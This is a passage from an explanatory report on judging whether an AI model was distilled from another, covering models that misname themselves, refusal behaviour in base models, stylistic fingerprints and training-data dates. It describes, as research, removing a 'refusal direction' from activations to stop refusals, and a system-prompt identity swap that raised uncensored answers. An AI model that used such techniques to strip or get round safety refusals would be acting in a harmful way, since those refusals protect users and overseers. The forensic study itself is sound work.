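Moonshot's staff discussed this on Reddit two days after the release. *Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 is 'open,' 595GB, and built for agent swarms* (Nuñez, 2026) reports that they said K2.5 very probably answers "Kimi" when it has the right system prompt. With an empty one, it enters an "undefined area" where its answers reflect the pre-training data. Moonshot had given extra weight to recent coding text from the internet, and it said the name Claude seemed more strongly associated with that text. The changelog of the model card, *Kimi K2.5*, shows that Moonshot removed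 the default system prompt on 29 January because it might confuse users. After that, people who ran the weights without writing their own system prompt were testing the condition in which the wrong name appears.

This is a web-contamination explanation, and a more specific one than xAI gave for Grok. If it is right, the base model should already favour Claude's name, and so should other developers' models if their training data contains as much recent code. However, K2 and K2-0905 named Claude just as consistently, so a choice made for K2.5 can't be the whole explanation unless Moonshot had made the same choice before. The staff also objected that K2.5 beats Claude on several benchmarks, but this is weak evidence against distillation, since a model trained on another's outputs can still beat it on some tests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accuses Moonshot, among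 other companies, of querying Claude on a large scale through fraudulent accounts. That accusation makes distillation more likely regardless of what Kimi calls itself.

Four months later, on 28 May 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. Within hours, people were reporting that when they asked the model in Chinese what it was, it called itself Qwen, Alibaba's model. One commentator declared that Anthropic had distilled Qwen. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* (Gjorgjievski, 2026) collected the reports. One user reproduced the answer through Anthropic's official interface, while others got DeepSeek or the correct name, and one got a correct answer just by switching to English.

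Gjorgjievski argues that distillation would probably make a model fail the same way every time, and that Chinese web pages full of Qwen's self-introductions are a likelier cause. This conclusion is plausible, but an intermittent error does not rule out distillation, since Kimi K2.5 also gives its correct name much of the time. Kimi and the Claude models differ in which wrong names they give. In a test across eight languages, nearly all of Kimi's wrong answers named Claude. Opus 4.8 went wrong only in Chinese, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT on one Chinese prompt and DeepSeek on another.

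If web text is responsible, the wrong name should vary with the language of the question, because Chinese pages are more likely to quote Chinese chatbots. Most of the Claude results fit this pattern, but one fits less well because an Anthropic model in the larger sweep called itself DeepSeek in Russian. An OpenAI model in the same sweep named Anthropic as its developer when asked in Chinese.

When a model gives the wrong name, it is more likely that its training data included another model's text or text about that model. If the wrong name is always the same, that also points to a concentrated source. But a wrong name isn't sufficient proof of distillation. If it were, Kimi calling itself Claude would prove that Kimi was distilled from Claude, but Claude calling itself Qwen would also prove that Anthropic distilled Qwen.

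### What gives a wrong name weight

Consistently giving the same wrong name is stronger evidence of distillation than often giving wrong names. In the larger sweep, a model called Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but it used more than a dozen names and the most common made up less than half. This suggests it never learned any identity. A mixed crawl is less likely to produce a single stable name, but a concentrated public source could, such as OLMo 2's fine-tuning mixture. The assistant versions of OLMo consistently named ChatGPT.

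An exact version number looks like much stronger evidence of distillation, since casual web text mostly says "Claude" or "ChatGPT". According to *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, Greenblatt got Kimi K3 to produce dated identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101" by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply and letting it continue. The real Claude models never gave such identifiers for themselves. Similarly, Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, found that recent Claude and OpenAI models without a system prompt could name their family but not their tier or version.

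So Kimi probably did not learn these identifiers from Claude's answers about its identity. The records of a program that queries Claude contain the identifier next to each answer, and careless use of such records would put the identifier in the training data. But programmers also write the identifier into their code whenever they call the model, and much of that code is public, so Moonshot's emphasis on recent coding text could have the same effect. K3 reportedly did this only with Claude's identifiers, which somewhat favours distillation because public code must also contain many of OpenAI's. A prefill also steers the model toward an answer, so testers should count the claims it prompts separately from spontaneous ones.

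A name that a model gives without being asked for it deserves more weight than one the tester suggested, because models are very suggestible about identity. In the Kimi K3 test, six other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, each accepted the name Kimi ten times out of ten when their system prompts included "You are Kimi". In the larger sweep, "Are you Qwen?" got more false agreement than the same question about any other real chatbot, while practically no model agreed that it was Mistral or Llama. An investigator who asks only about the suspected teacher can easily mistake suggestibility for evidence of distillation.

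Indirect questions raise a similar difficulty, because they find errors that a plain question misses but also invite the model to invent an answer. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models with 12 prompts that wrapped the identity question in a story, a puzzle or an image. One asked which organisation a detective in a low-budget film would accuse of having made the model. If the reply was vague, another AI model pressed for an answer up to three times. The share of conversations in which the model directly claimed a wrong identity ranged from 0 to 82%. To allow for invention, Krishna and Jain counted hedged and fictional answers separately, but the AI judge that sorted the answers sometimes applied the distinction inconsistently.

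### Names that survive cleaning

*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* suggests that a distilled model can give its teacher's name even when that name has been removed from the training data. This weakens a common objection to reading anything into a wrong name, which is that a competent distiller would replace "Claude" with its own product's name before training. The experimenters collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from teachers such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, deleted every example that mentioned a model or a laboratory, and fine-tuned open models on the rest. Many of the fine-tuned models still began to call themselves GPT or Claude.

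The likely reason is that the open models had already been trained on text about both chatbots and associated each name with a way of writing. Training them to write like Claude then made "Claude" the more probable answer when they were asked which model they were. A developer who had cleaned the data carefully could still end up with a model that gives its teacher's name as its own.

The result also makes web contamination a little more plausible, since unlabelled chatbot prose from a crawl could have the same effect on a model, though a mixed crawl would have it much less consistently. And it means that a model giving a teacher's name and writing in that teacher's style may not be independent findings.

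A model can also give another model's name without writing in its style. Kimi K3 called itself Claude but used one of Claude's characteristic phrasings about as rarely as an ordinary model would. Its writing changed little when it was told that it was Claude.

### When the test gives the wrong result

Routing errors produce false positives. Many users reach a model through a reseller, and a dishonest reseller can advertise Claude Opus 4.8 but forward the questions to a cheaper model with an instruction to call itself Opus 4.8. If the instruction fails, the customer sees "Claude" call itself Qwen. Some of the reports from May 2026 may have started this way. Routing can't explain all of them, because in the larger sweep the error rate for Opus 4.8 was about the same through Anthropic's own interface as through two other hosts. The rate was significantly higher on a third host, Google's Vertex,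 for reasons the test did not establish.

Identity training produces false negatives. A developer can remove the wrong name by fine-tuning a model on a few examples of the right answer, as iFlytek seems to have done with Spark, and everything else the model learned stays. Krishna and Jain found that the rate of direct wrong claims about identity fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. They suspect that stronger identity training caused the drops but did not confirm it. The change can also happen within days. Kimi K3 called itself Claude in four of ten answers on 17 July 2026, and three days later it gave its right name in all ten.

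A hypothetical example shows how much identity training weakens this test. Suppose that, without such training, 60% of distilled models would name their teacher, and 10% of models with only web contamination would give the same name. Finding no wrong name then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, which is moderate evidence against distillation. If identity training removes nine in ten of these errors in both groups, the ratio becomes 0.94 / 0.99, or about 0.95, so a correct name is almost no evidence either way.

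The same problem affects comparisons between models. Greenblatt's reference models, a Qwen and a GPT model, never called themselves Claude in 48 answers each. This does not prove, as people have claimed, that Kimi's habit of calling itself Claude came from somewhere other than the shared web, because zero in 48 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and both developers may have trained their models thoroughly to give the right name. In its reasoning, Kimi K3 mentioned OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic as a creator it should avoid claiming, which is a sign of such training. Training a model not to call itself ChatGPT may leave "Claude" as the most likely remaining mistake.

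### Base models refuse too

Refusals raise the same question as names. Developers have usually assumed that a model learns to refuse in fine-tuning. If so, a refusal that resembles ChatGPT's would suggest that the fine-tuning data included ChatGPT's text. In 2024, researchers tested the assumption on three pairs of models, each made up of a base model and an assistant built from it. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Meta's LLaMA 1 (7 billion). The assistant built from LLaMA 1 was Vicuna.

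They gave every model the same 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. The base models got the requests as a dialogue, so that the natural continuation was an assistant's reply. An answer counted as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the assistants 90%.

The researchers then looked inside the models. They ran each one on 32 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, averaged its internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) for each kind and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a "refusal direction". When they added it to the base models' activations, the models refused over 88% of the harmful requests and started refusing harmless ones too. They also removed it. With c as an activation vector and r̂ as the refusal direction scaled to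 length one, the edited activation is

c′ = c − (c · r̂) r̂

This removes only the component of c along the refusal direction. Doing so nearly stopped the refusals in the base versions of Qwen and Gemma. Directions taken from the assistant models also worked in these base models, which suggests that fine-tuning had mostly strengthened an existing mechanism.

Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were trained after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so ChatGPT answers in their training data might have taught them to refuse. LLaMA 1 was the control because its web text dates from before the release. Its other sources, such as books and code, were a small part of the mixture and unlikely to contain chatbot refusals. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the requests.

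LLaMA 1's refusals tended to be short and blunt, while those of the Qwen and Gemma base models often sounded like a chatbot's. When the researchers steered LLaMA 1 with its own refusal direction, it often said that it did not understand or did not know how to help, whereas Vicuna gave long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction did not stop the LLaMA 1 base model from refusing. The difference may be due to ChatGPT's influence on the later models, but LLaMA 1 was also weaker and sometimes just repeated the request, and the experiment could not separate these two possible causes.

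### Were they really base models?

Critics of the experiment objected that two of the three base models had not learned from ordinary web text alone. They suspected that Alibaba had used earlier Qwen models to write pre-training data for Qwen 1.5 and mixed in instruction data, as its report on the next version, Qwen2, describes. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pre-training data, and one critic thought this might explain the model's refusals, since a model trained on few examples of people complying with harmful requests may be more likely to continue such a request with a refusal.

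One of the researchers replied that these models had still learned by predicting text, and that LLaMA 1 looked like a base model in the strict sense. The researcher also tried Pythia, the pre-chatbot model family that Šekrst later used as a control. The 12-billion-parameter version refused 13% of the harmful requests. It refused all of them when the prompt opened with Vicuna's description of a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these refusals were again claims of incompetence. The most insistent critic withdrew part of the objection after considering LLaMA 1. The researchers added the filtered and synthetic data to their list of limitations.

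Others offered a simpler explanation: people on the internet often say they can't help with something, so a model continuing a dialogue between a user and an assistant will sometimes predict that the assistant declines. Much of the effect comes from the prompt, as Pythia's jump from 13% to 100% shows. This explanation also reconciles the result with Šekrst's finding that OLMo 2's base version rarely described itself as an AI, because a model can refuse without saying what it is.

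The control tells us more about distillation than the averages do. A model that never saw ChatGPT's answers can refuse half of a list of harmful requests, so refusal alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The chatbot-like manner of the later base models is somewhat more informative, but it is evidence of AI text in pre-training, which could have come from a web crawl or the developer's own synthetic data.

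### Wording, policies and choices

Two models' refusals may resemble each other in their stock wording, in a reference to one company's rules, or in which requests they refuse. These similarities differ a great deal as evidence.

Stock wording is the weakest evidence of distillation. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" isn't specific to any company, and developers train their assistants to be polite in similar ways.

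A company's own policy text is much more specific. Grok's appeal to OpenAI's policy was also unprompted, since nobody had asked Grok who made it. But policy text is weak evidence of how the text reached the model, because crawls and downloaded datasets can both contain it. A careful distiller would search the collected answers for the teacher's company name and delete any matches. Leftover policy text therefore suggests that nobody checked the data closely, which fits a crawl or an uncleaned download at least as well as planned copying.

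Agreement on which requests to refuse could in principle reveal more, because it reflects many small decisions about borderline cases that stray web text would be unlikely to teach. Obvious cases are useless for this. Suppose two unrelated models each refuse 90 of 100 plainly harmful requests. They will agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement expected by chance pₑ:

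κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

If the two models agree on 86% of the requests, κ is 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22, which is low despite the high raw agreement. The test works better with requests that models refuse about half the time. It also needs a comparison with unrelated models, which will agree more often than chance because developers often draw their rules from the same laws and public concerns.

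Both models also need the same system prompt. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave uncensored answers to 17% of a set of politically sensitive questions about China. When the experimenters told it that it was Claude, the figure rose to 85%. Some refusals come from the provider's filter rather than the model. Moonshot's service rejected 40 of 48 such requests to Kimi K3 before they reached the model, so a comparison through that service would mostly have measured the filter.

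### Refusals as a sign of lineage

Overall refusal rates vary widely even among one company's models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured false refusals, where a model declines a harmless task, in 16 models from nine families. The prompts asked each model to answer as a person from a particular social group. When the task was to judge whether a text was offensive, Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of the time, Llama 3 8B refused 23.45%, and later Llama 3 versions hardly ever refused. Since one developer's successive models can differ this much, a similar refusal rate in a rival's model is weak evidence of copying, and a different rate does not rule it out.

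Researchers with access to the weights can compare models by the refusal direction described above. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) computed this direction at each layer of a model and averaged it over the middle layers. They then compared models by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Independently trained models scored close to 0. For 76 models that other people had made by compressing, fine-tuning or merging known ones, the method identified the right original family every time.

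This fingerprint tests where a model's weights came from, not whether the model was distilled. One model Xu and Sheng examined was a version of Llama 3.1 distilled from DeepSeek. Its similarity to four ordinary descendants of Llama 3.1 was between 0.53 and 0.63, lower than most of the scores among those four but well above the level for unrelated models. The fingerprint still matched it to Llama, which had supplied the weights. Xu and Sheng did not report a comparison with DeepSeek, which had supplied the answers.

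Such a comparison would probably find little, because two models that start training from different random weights usually represent the same idea in different internal directions, even if one later learns from the other's answers. A high similarity is therefore strong evidence that one model was built from the other's weights, and a similarity near zero is strong evidence against this. Neither result shows whether the developer trained one model on the other's outputs.

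## Characteristic words, phrasing and formatting

A developer can train a model to stop giving the wrong name for itself with a few examples, but a teacher model's way of writing is much harder to remove because it runs through every answer. Anyone with chat access can measure how similar two models' styles are, but they also need to know how similar two unconnected models would be.

### Setting up the comparison

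The investigator gives the same prompts to the subject model, several possible teachers and some control models, which are about as old as the subject model and have no suspected link to the teachers. The prompts have to match because most of the words in an answer depend on the topic. For example, any two models asked for a bread recipe will write "flour" and "yeast".

The investigator can then compare the models' answers by their words and short phrases, the order of nouns and verbs, layout (headings, bold type, lists), and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that roughly represent what a text means. Because a search through thousands of phrases will always turn up some that two models share by chance, it is best to pick the telling phrases from the answers to half of the prompts and count them in the answers to the other half.

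Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, measured how much matched prompts help identify the model behind a text. They collected answers to 799 prompts from models of eight families and trained a simple classifier to name the model that wrote each answer. Using embeddings alone, the classifier was right 66% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 84% when they subtracted the average embedding of all eight answers to a prompt from each answer's embedding, which removes what the answers have in common.

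### Which features identify a model

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a larger classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It identified the right chatbot for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. They then repeated the training on altered versions of the text to find out what the classifier was relying on.

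| What was left of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full text | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

The models can be told apart mostly by their word choice. GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "overall", Claude favoured "according to" and "based on", and the models even differed in how often they used "the" and "and". The results for paraphrase and translation suggest that what a model mentions, and in how much detail, is also distinctive.

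Modarres and colleagues found that rewriting reduced accuracy more, but they had less than a tenth as much text per model and a simpler classifier, which may account for much of the difference. Using all their features together, they identified 81% of the original answers, 72% after a full paraphrase, and 56% when they also stripped out formatting, capitals and punctuation. Accuracy fell most when they used only layout and length, from 52% on the original answers to 26% on the stripped ones. A developer can also change the layout of a model's answers with one line of instructions, so a different layout is poor evidence that the model did not learn from a given teacher.

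These accuracies apply when the true author is one of the classifier's options. Sun and colleagues also left each model out of the training in turn and recorded how the classifier labeled that model's answers. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, and it also strongly favored ChatGPT for Claude's and Gemini's. This is probably because ChatGPT's style is close to the average chatbot's, so ChatGPT is the nearest match when the true author is missing. Someone who tested only Grok could mistake the 82.8% for evidence that Grok was distilled from ChatGPT.

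Similar style also doesn't show which model learned from the other. In the experiment, the classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a great deal of AI-written text. But GPT-4o came out months before Phi-4, so it did not learn its style from Phi-4.

### What a student inherits

Sun and colleagues showed that training on a chatbot's answers transfers its style. They fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on UltraChat, a public dataset of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8% (chance is 50%). They also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier told the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy.

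Naming an unknown teacher is harder. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem using five open teachers: two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B. The student was always GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that had not been trained on chatbot text. The researchers fine-tuned it on one teacher's answers at a time, using seven datasets that covered summarising, question answering and following general instructions. For the question-answering datasets, the student learned the teacher's reasoning as well as the answer.

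The obvious methods for identifying the teacher failed. A language model usually predicts its own text well, so the true teacher should predict its student's text better than the other candidates do. Often it didn't, and Gemma predicted its own student's film-review summaries much worse than other students' summaries.

Measuring the overlap between the student's words and each teacher's did no better. For a student of the smaller Llama on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, the overlap score was 0.54 with the true teacher and 0.56 with both the larger Llama and Mixtral. A score based on meaning also ranked the larger Llama first. Across the experiments, similarity scores separated true teachers from false ones with an AUC of about 0.52. (AUC is the chance that a true match outscores a false one, so 0.5 is guessing.) This is probably because all the answers to a question share its subject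 matter, which obscures the small differences in style.

Wadhwa and colleagues then used part-of-speech templates, which are sequences of grammatical labels rather than specific words. Software labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective or other part of speech. "The river crossed a valley" becomes determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun, which contains two templates of length four. They took the 50 most common templates of that length in the teachers' answers and recorded which of them each answer contained. They trained a classifier to identify the teacher from this record and then ran it on the student's answers. For comparison, they trained another classifier on sequences of up to four words.

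| Dataset | Word sequences | Part-of-speech templates |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-DailyMail (news summaries) | 58% | 60% |
| PubMed (biomedical summaries) | 68% | 71% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film-review summaries) | 44% | 54% |
| CommonsenseQA | 56% | 69% |
| OpenbookQA | 48% | 51% |
| QuaRel (questions about physical effects) | 50% | 59% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 56% | 55% |

Guessing would give 20%, so both methods found a real trace. Word sequences carry information about the teacher once a classifier has learned which ones matter, but the raw overlap score is useless. Templates were better on six of the seven datasets, all except Alpaca, which is the closest to how a developer would distil a general chatbot.

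The design also made the task easier than a real case. Each student had one teacher, no later training and no earlier exposure to AI text, and the true teacher was always among the five. The classifier had no "none of these" option, so it would have assigned a teacher even to a model that had only learned chatbot prose from the web.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* tested the templates under harder conditions, on two small Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1 and twelve models that other groups had made by training those two further. The templates correctly picked R1 from ten candidates for nine of the twelve on mathematics prompts, but for only one on conversational prompts.

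The study's own method, SCOUT, also uses grammatical patterns but corrects for what the candidates have in common. It averages each candidate's patterns into a profile and discards the 15% that vary least between candidates. For each prompt it measures the distance d from the subject model's answer to a candidate's profile, along with μ, the average distance from the other candidates' answers to that profile. With σ as the spread of those other distances, the score is

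Z = average of (d − μ) / σ

A clearly negative Z means that the subject model is closer to the candidate than the other candidates are. SCOUT picked R1 for all twelve models on both kinds of prompt. It can also return no match. In a separate test on 38 newly distilled students, it identified the right teacher for 33, and when the true teacher was removed from the list, it returned no match for any student. Without the true teacher, the templates still pointed to one of the remaining candidates for 11 of the 19 students trained on mathematics.

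A SCOUT result is therefore much better evidence than a raw resemblance. But the four candidate teachers in the 38-student test were open models, whose text is presumably much rarer online than ChatGPT's. So the test doesn't show how often SCOUT would wrongly identify ChatGPT as the teacher of a model trained only on web text.

A student can also remain easy to tell apart from its teacher. Modarres and colleagues compared three students with their teachers and could identify which had written an answer 75%, 78% and 99.6% of the time. Two of the students were cut-down versions of their teachers, which is a different procedure from training on collected answers, so the figures may not apply exactly to models trained that way. Still, being able to tell two models apart doesn't rule out deliberate distillation.

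### Habits of all chatbots and habits of one

Most of the expressions that readers recognise as AI writing belong to no particular model. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, compared the fiction of 67 models with human writing. For each word or phrase p they calculated

ρ(p) = frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text

and listed the words with the highest ratios for each model. "Flickered" was among the top 120 words for 98.5% of the models. A phrase on the pattern of "voice barely a whisper" was among the top 40 three-word phrases for 68.7%. The ratios can be enormous: Gemma 3 12B used the name Elara about 85,000 times as often as people do.

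A high ρ shows that a word is typical of AI text, and "flickered" would have a high ρ in almost any model, as would "delve" and the other expressions that Hugging Face counted in FineWeb. To point to a particular teacher, a word has to be common in that teacher's answers and rare in other models' answers, so the useful ratio has the word's frequency in other models' answers as its denominator.

Rawat and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B used numbered "Step" headings in all 200 mathematics answers they checked, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of its answers. Other models could easily write the same sentence, so how often the control models use it matters as much as how often Claude does. A distiller can also suppress such markers by customising the prompt used to collect the answers.

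Identifying a model's version is even harder. Modarres and colleagues could tell Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.3 70B only 66% of the time when given a single answer, compared with 50% for guessing. An investigator has to pool many answers to identify the version.

A phrase characteristic of one model also becomes weaker evidence of distillation as people post that model's text online, because other models trained on a later web crawl can learn it there. The programmer Armin Ronacher saw signs of this spread in May 2026. Words that were unusually common in Ronacher's sessions with AI coding tools had also spiked on Google Trends, which tracks searches. Ronacher calls the exercise "not entirely scientific" and says the spikes could have other causes.

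Investigators can check whether a phrase was already in circulation by searching a public crawl from before the subject model's data cutoff. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) describes infini-gram, a search engine from the American research institute Ai2 that counts how often a phrase occurs in very large text collections. A phrase is weak evidence for any teacher if it is common in the crawl and stronger evidence if it is absent, although the developer's private crawl may have contained pages that the public one missed.

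The best-known markers may now be the least useful. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks models by how repetitively they write, scored sixteen kinds of expression associated with AI. For six of them, including three of the most famous, the typical model no longer exceeded the human rate in any kind of writing where the benchmark could score them. Dashes still showed the largest gap, but the age of the human comparison texts may explain part of it.

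### Convergence between models

Even models from rival companies give very similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and compared the answers by the similarity of their embeddings, where 1 means identical. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both models wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

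The score and the shared wording are weaker evidence of distillation than a comparison of only those two models would suggest. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max, and OpenAI's models scored fairly high with many models from other companies. Jiang and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they suggest shared data suppliers or contamination by AI-written text as possible explanations.

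Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the prompt alone produces much of this similarity. Jiang and colleagues' baseline was pairs of answers to different prompts, which score about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains.

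The two teams disagree about whether AI is making writing more uniform. Settling this would require comparing models with people, and Schaeffer and colleagues dropped a small trial of such a comparison because they suspected that most of the paid participants had submitted AI-written answers. Whichever team is right, a similarity of 0.8 between a subject model and a suspected teacher is ordinary, and only the excess over the control models' scores counts as evidence.

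The control models may themselves have been distilled. If many developers trained on ChatGPT's answers, the controls will share ChatGPT's habits, and comparing the subject model with them will hide real distillation from ChatGPT. The method is therefore better at detecting distillation from an unusual teacher than from a popular one.

### A worked example

Suppose an investigator collects 1,000 answers from each model and counts how many contain each of two phrases. All the numbers are assumed.

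| Answers containing the phrase, per 1,000 | People | Teacher | Subject model | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase A | 1 | 60 | 45 | 40 |
| Phrase B | 1 | 60 | 45 | 2 |

Without the last column, the two phrases look equally damning. The subject model uses each one 45 times as often as people do and three-quarters as often as the teacher. With t, s and c as the rates for the teacher, the subject model and the control, the share of the gap between control and teacher that the subject model has closed is

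(s − c) / (t − c)

For phrase A this is 5/20, or 25%. But the subject model and the control differ by only 5 answers in 1,000, and the standard error of that difference (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is about 9, so the difference may be due to chance. Phrase A is probably common among chatbots of this age. For phrase B the share is 43/58, or 74%, and the difference of 43 is more than six times its standard error of about 7, so the subject model has a habit of the teacher's that the control lacks.

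The habit could still have come from the web if phrase B spread there after the control's data cutoff. Several controls with cutoffs close to the subject model's would make that less likely, and a few dozen phrases chosen in advance would be much better evidence than one.

### DeepSeek's move towards Gemini

In June 2025, Sam Paech, who led the *Antislop* paper, made news by observing that the wording of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a newly released update of R1, had moved away from that of OpenAI's models and towards that of Google's Gemini. Paech thought DeepSeek had probably switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's.

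*Using 'Slop Forensics' to Determine Model Ancestry* (2025) describes Paech's software, which generates creative writing with each model, builds a profile of the words and phrases that model overuses, and passes the profiles to a program that biologists use to draw family trees. In the version that Paech and colleagues later published, a profile holds 120 words and 80 short phrases, each of which must appear in answers to at least three prompts. The distance between two models depends on how differently their profiles rank these items.

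This is better than comparing one suspect with one teacher, because dozens of other models serve as controls. But a tree-drawing program places every model next to some other model, whether or not either learned from the other. It also gives each model a single position, although a developer can train a model on several teachers. The profiles cover only fiction, so they could miss a teacher whose answers DeepSeek used for mathematics or code.

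The web-contamination reply was that the internet is full of AI-written text, so models drift towards the same words without anyone copying. This is a good answer to the claim that the original R1 wrote like OpenAI's models, since a likeness to ChatGPT is close to the default for any chatbot, but it explains the later move towards Gemini less well. ChatGPT was more widely used and had been public for longer, so training on a newer crawl should mostly have reinforced the likeness to OpenAI. DeepSeek also described R1-0528 as the product of further post-training, and if the base model stayed the same, it was not trained on a newer crawl.

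The change in wording is moderate evidence that Gemini's answers entered R1-0528's post-training. It is much weaker evidence that DeepSeek collected those answers itself instead of downloading them. Other changes to post-training could also have altered the style without any text from Gemini. Profiling other developers' models before and after the same months would help test these explanations. If those models had also moved towards Gemini's style, the case against DeepSeek would be much weaker.

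## What dates can rule out

The case against R1-0528 depends partly on whether DeepSeek had trained its base model on a newer crawl. Because a crawl can't contain text written after it was collected, dates can sometimes rule out web contamination altogether, which a comparison of styles can't do.

If a trait first appeared in a teacher after the subject model's last web crawl, the subject model did not get it from the crawl. If the developer collected all its web text before November 2022, that text contains nothing from ChatGPT or any later chatbot, which is why LLaMA 1 could serve as the control in the refusal experiment. Neither inference covers post-training, which happens later and can bring in newer text in several ways.

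Dates that allow web contamination are little evidence for it. If the teacher's text was online before the crawl ended, contamination is possible, but the developer could also have queried the teacher during the same months. When the suspected teacher is ChatGPT, the dates allow both explanations for nearly every model released since 2023. Compatible dates are about equally probable under both explanations, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

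For the argument to work, the trait must also have been new with that teacher. If the teacher's earlier versions had the same habit, or people already wrote that way, the earlier date matters instead.

### Building the timeline

An investigator needs five dates, and each can mislead.

| Date | Where to find it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's release | The company's announcement or changelog | Testers may have had access earlier |
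| First public spread of the teacher's text | Dated posts, shared chats, public datasets, searches of old crawls | The earliest copy found may not be the earliest copy |
| Subject model's data cutoff | Model card, technical report, the tests described below | It may describe only part of the training data |
| Start of post-training | Technical report | Developers rarely publish it |
| Subject model's release | Announcement, upload date of the weights | A company can change a hosted model without renaming it |

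The web can be the source through pre-training only if the teacher's text spread online before the last crawl. Distillation is possible only if the developer had access to the teacher before post-training ended. The gap between the two models can be very short in that case, since Anthropic reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax switched its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. A public chatbot dataset can be the source only if its compiler published it before post-training ended.

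### Two examples

Suppose a developer last crawled the web in June 2025, started post-training in November and released its model in February 2026. The suspected teacher came out on 1 October 2025.

The two models share a habit that the teacher's earlier versions and the control models lack. The habit can't have come from the crawl, which ended three months before anyone could have posted the new teacher's answers. It could have come from distillation, because the developer had about four months to query the teacher. It could also have come from a dataset that someone else compiled that autumn, or from annotators who pasted in the new chatbot's answers. The dates therefore narrow the source to post-training, but they don't show that the developer queried the teacher.

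Now suppose the teacher's whole family of models has had the shared habit since 2023. Pages containing it had been online for about two years when the crawl ended, and the developer could have queried any version in that time. The dates therefore rule out neither web contamination nor distillation.

If the developer had released its model in September 2025, before the teacher came out, the model could not have learned from that teacher by any route, barring early access. The similarity would need another cause, such as a source both models shared.

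### Stated and effective cutoffs

The date of the last crawl decided the first example, but in real cases it is often the hardest date to establish. Developers usually state one cutoff for the whole model, even though different parts of the training data can end at different times.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, compared stated cutoffs with what models had learned. They took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) on the first 512 tokens of every version. A model should find the versions it trained on most familiar. For each month they averaged the middle 95% of the scores, giving P, and rescaled the averages so that different models could be compared:

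relative perplexity = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The month that scores 0 is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

For Pythia and two other model families trained on the Pile dataset, the effective cutoff was March 2020, the month the Pile's compilers copied Wikipedia. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model was most familiar with versions from around 2019.

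To find out why, Cheng and colleagues indexed nearly four trillion tokens from several training sets, searched them for near-copies of the articles, and matched each copy to the month whose version it most resembled. One cause was that new crawls contain old text. A Common Crawl snapshot from 2023 often contains Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016, and over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023.

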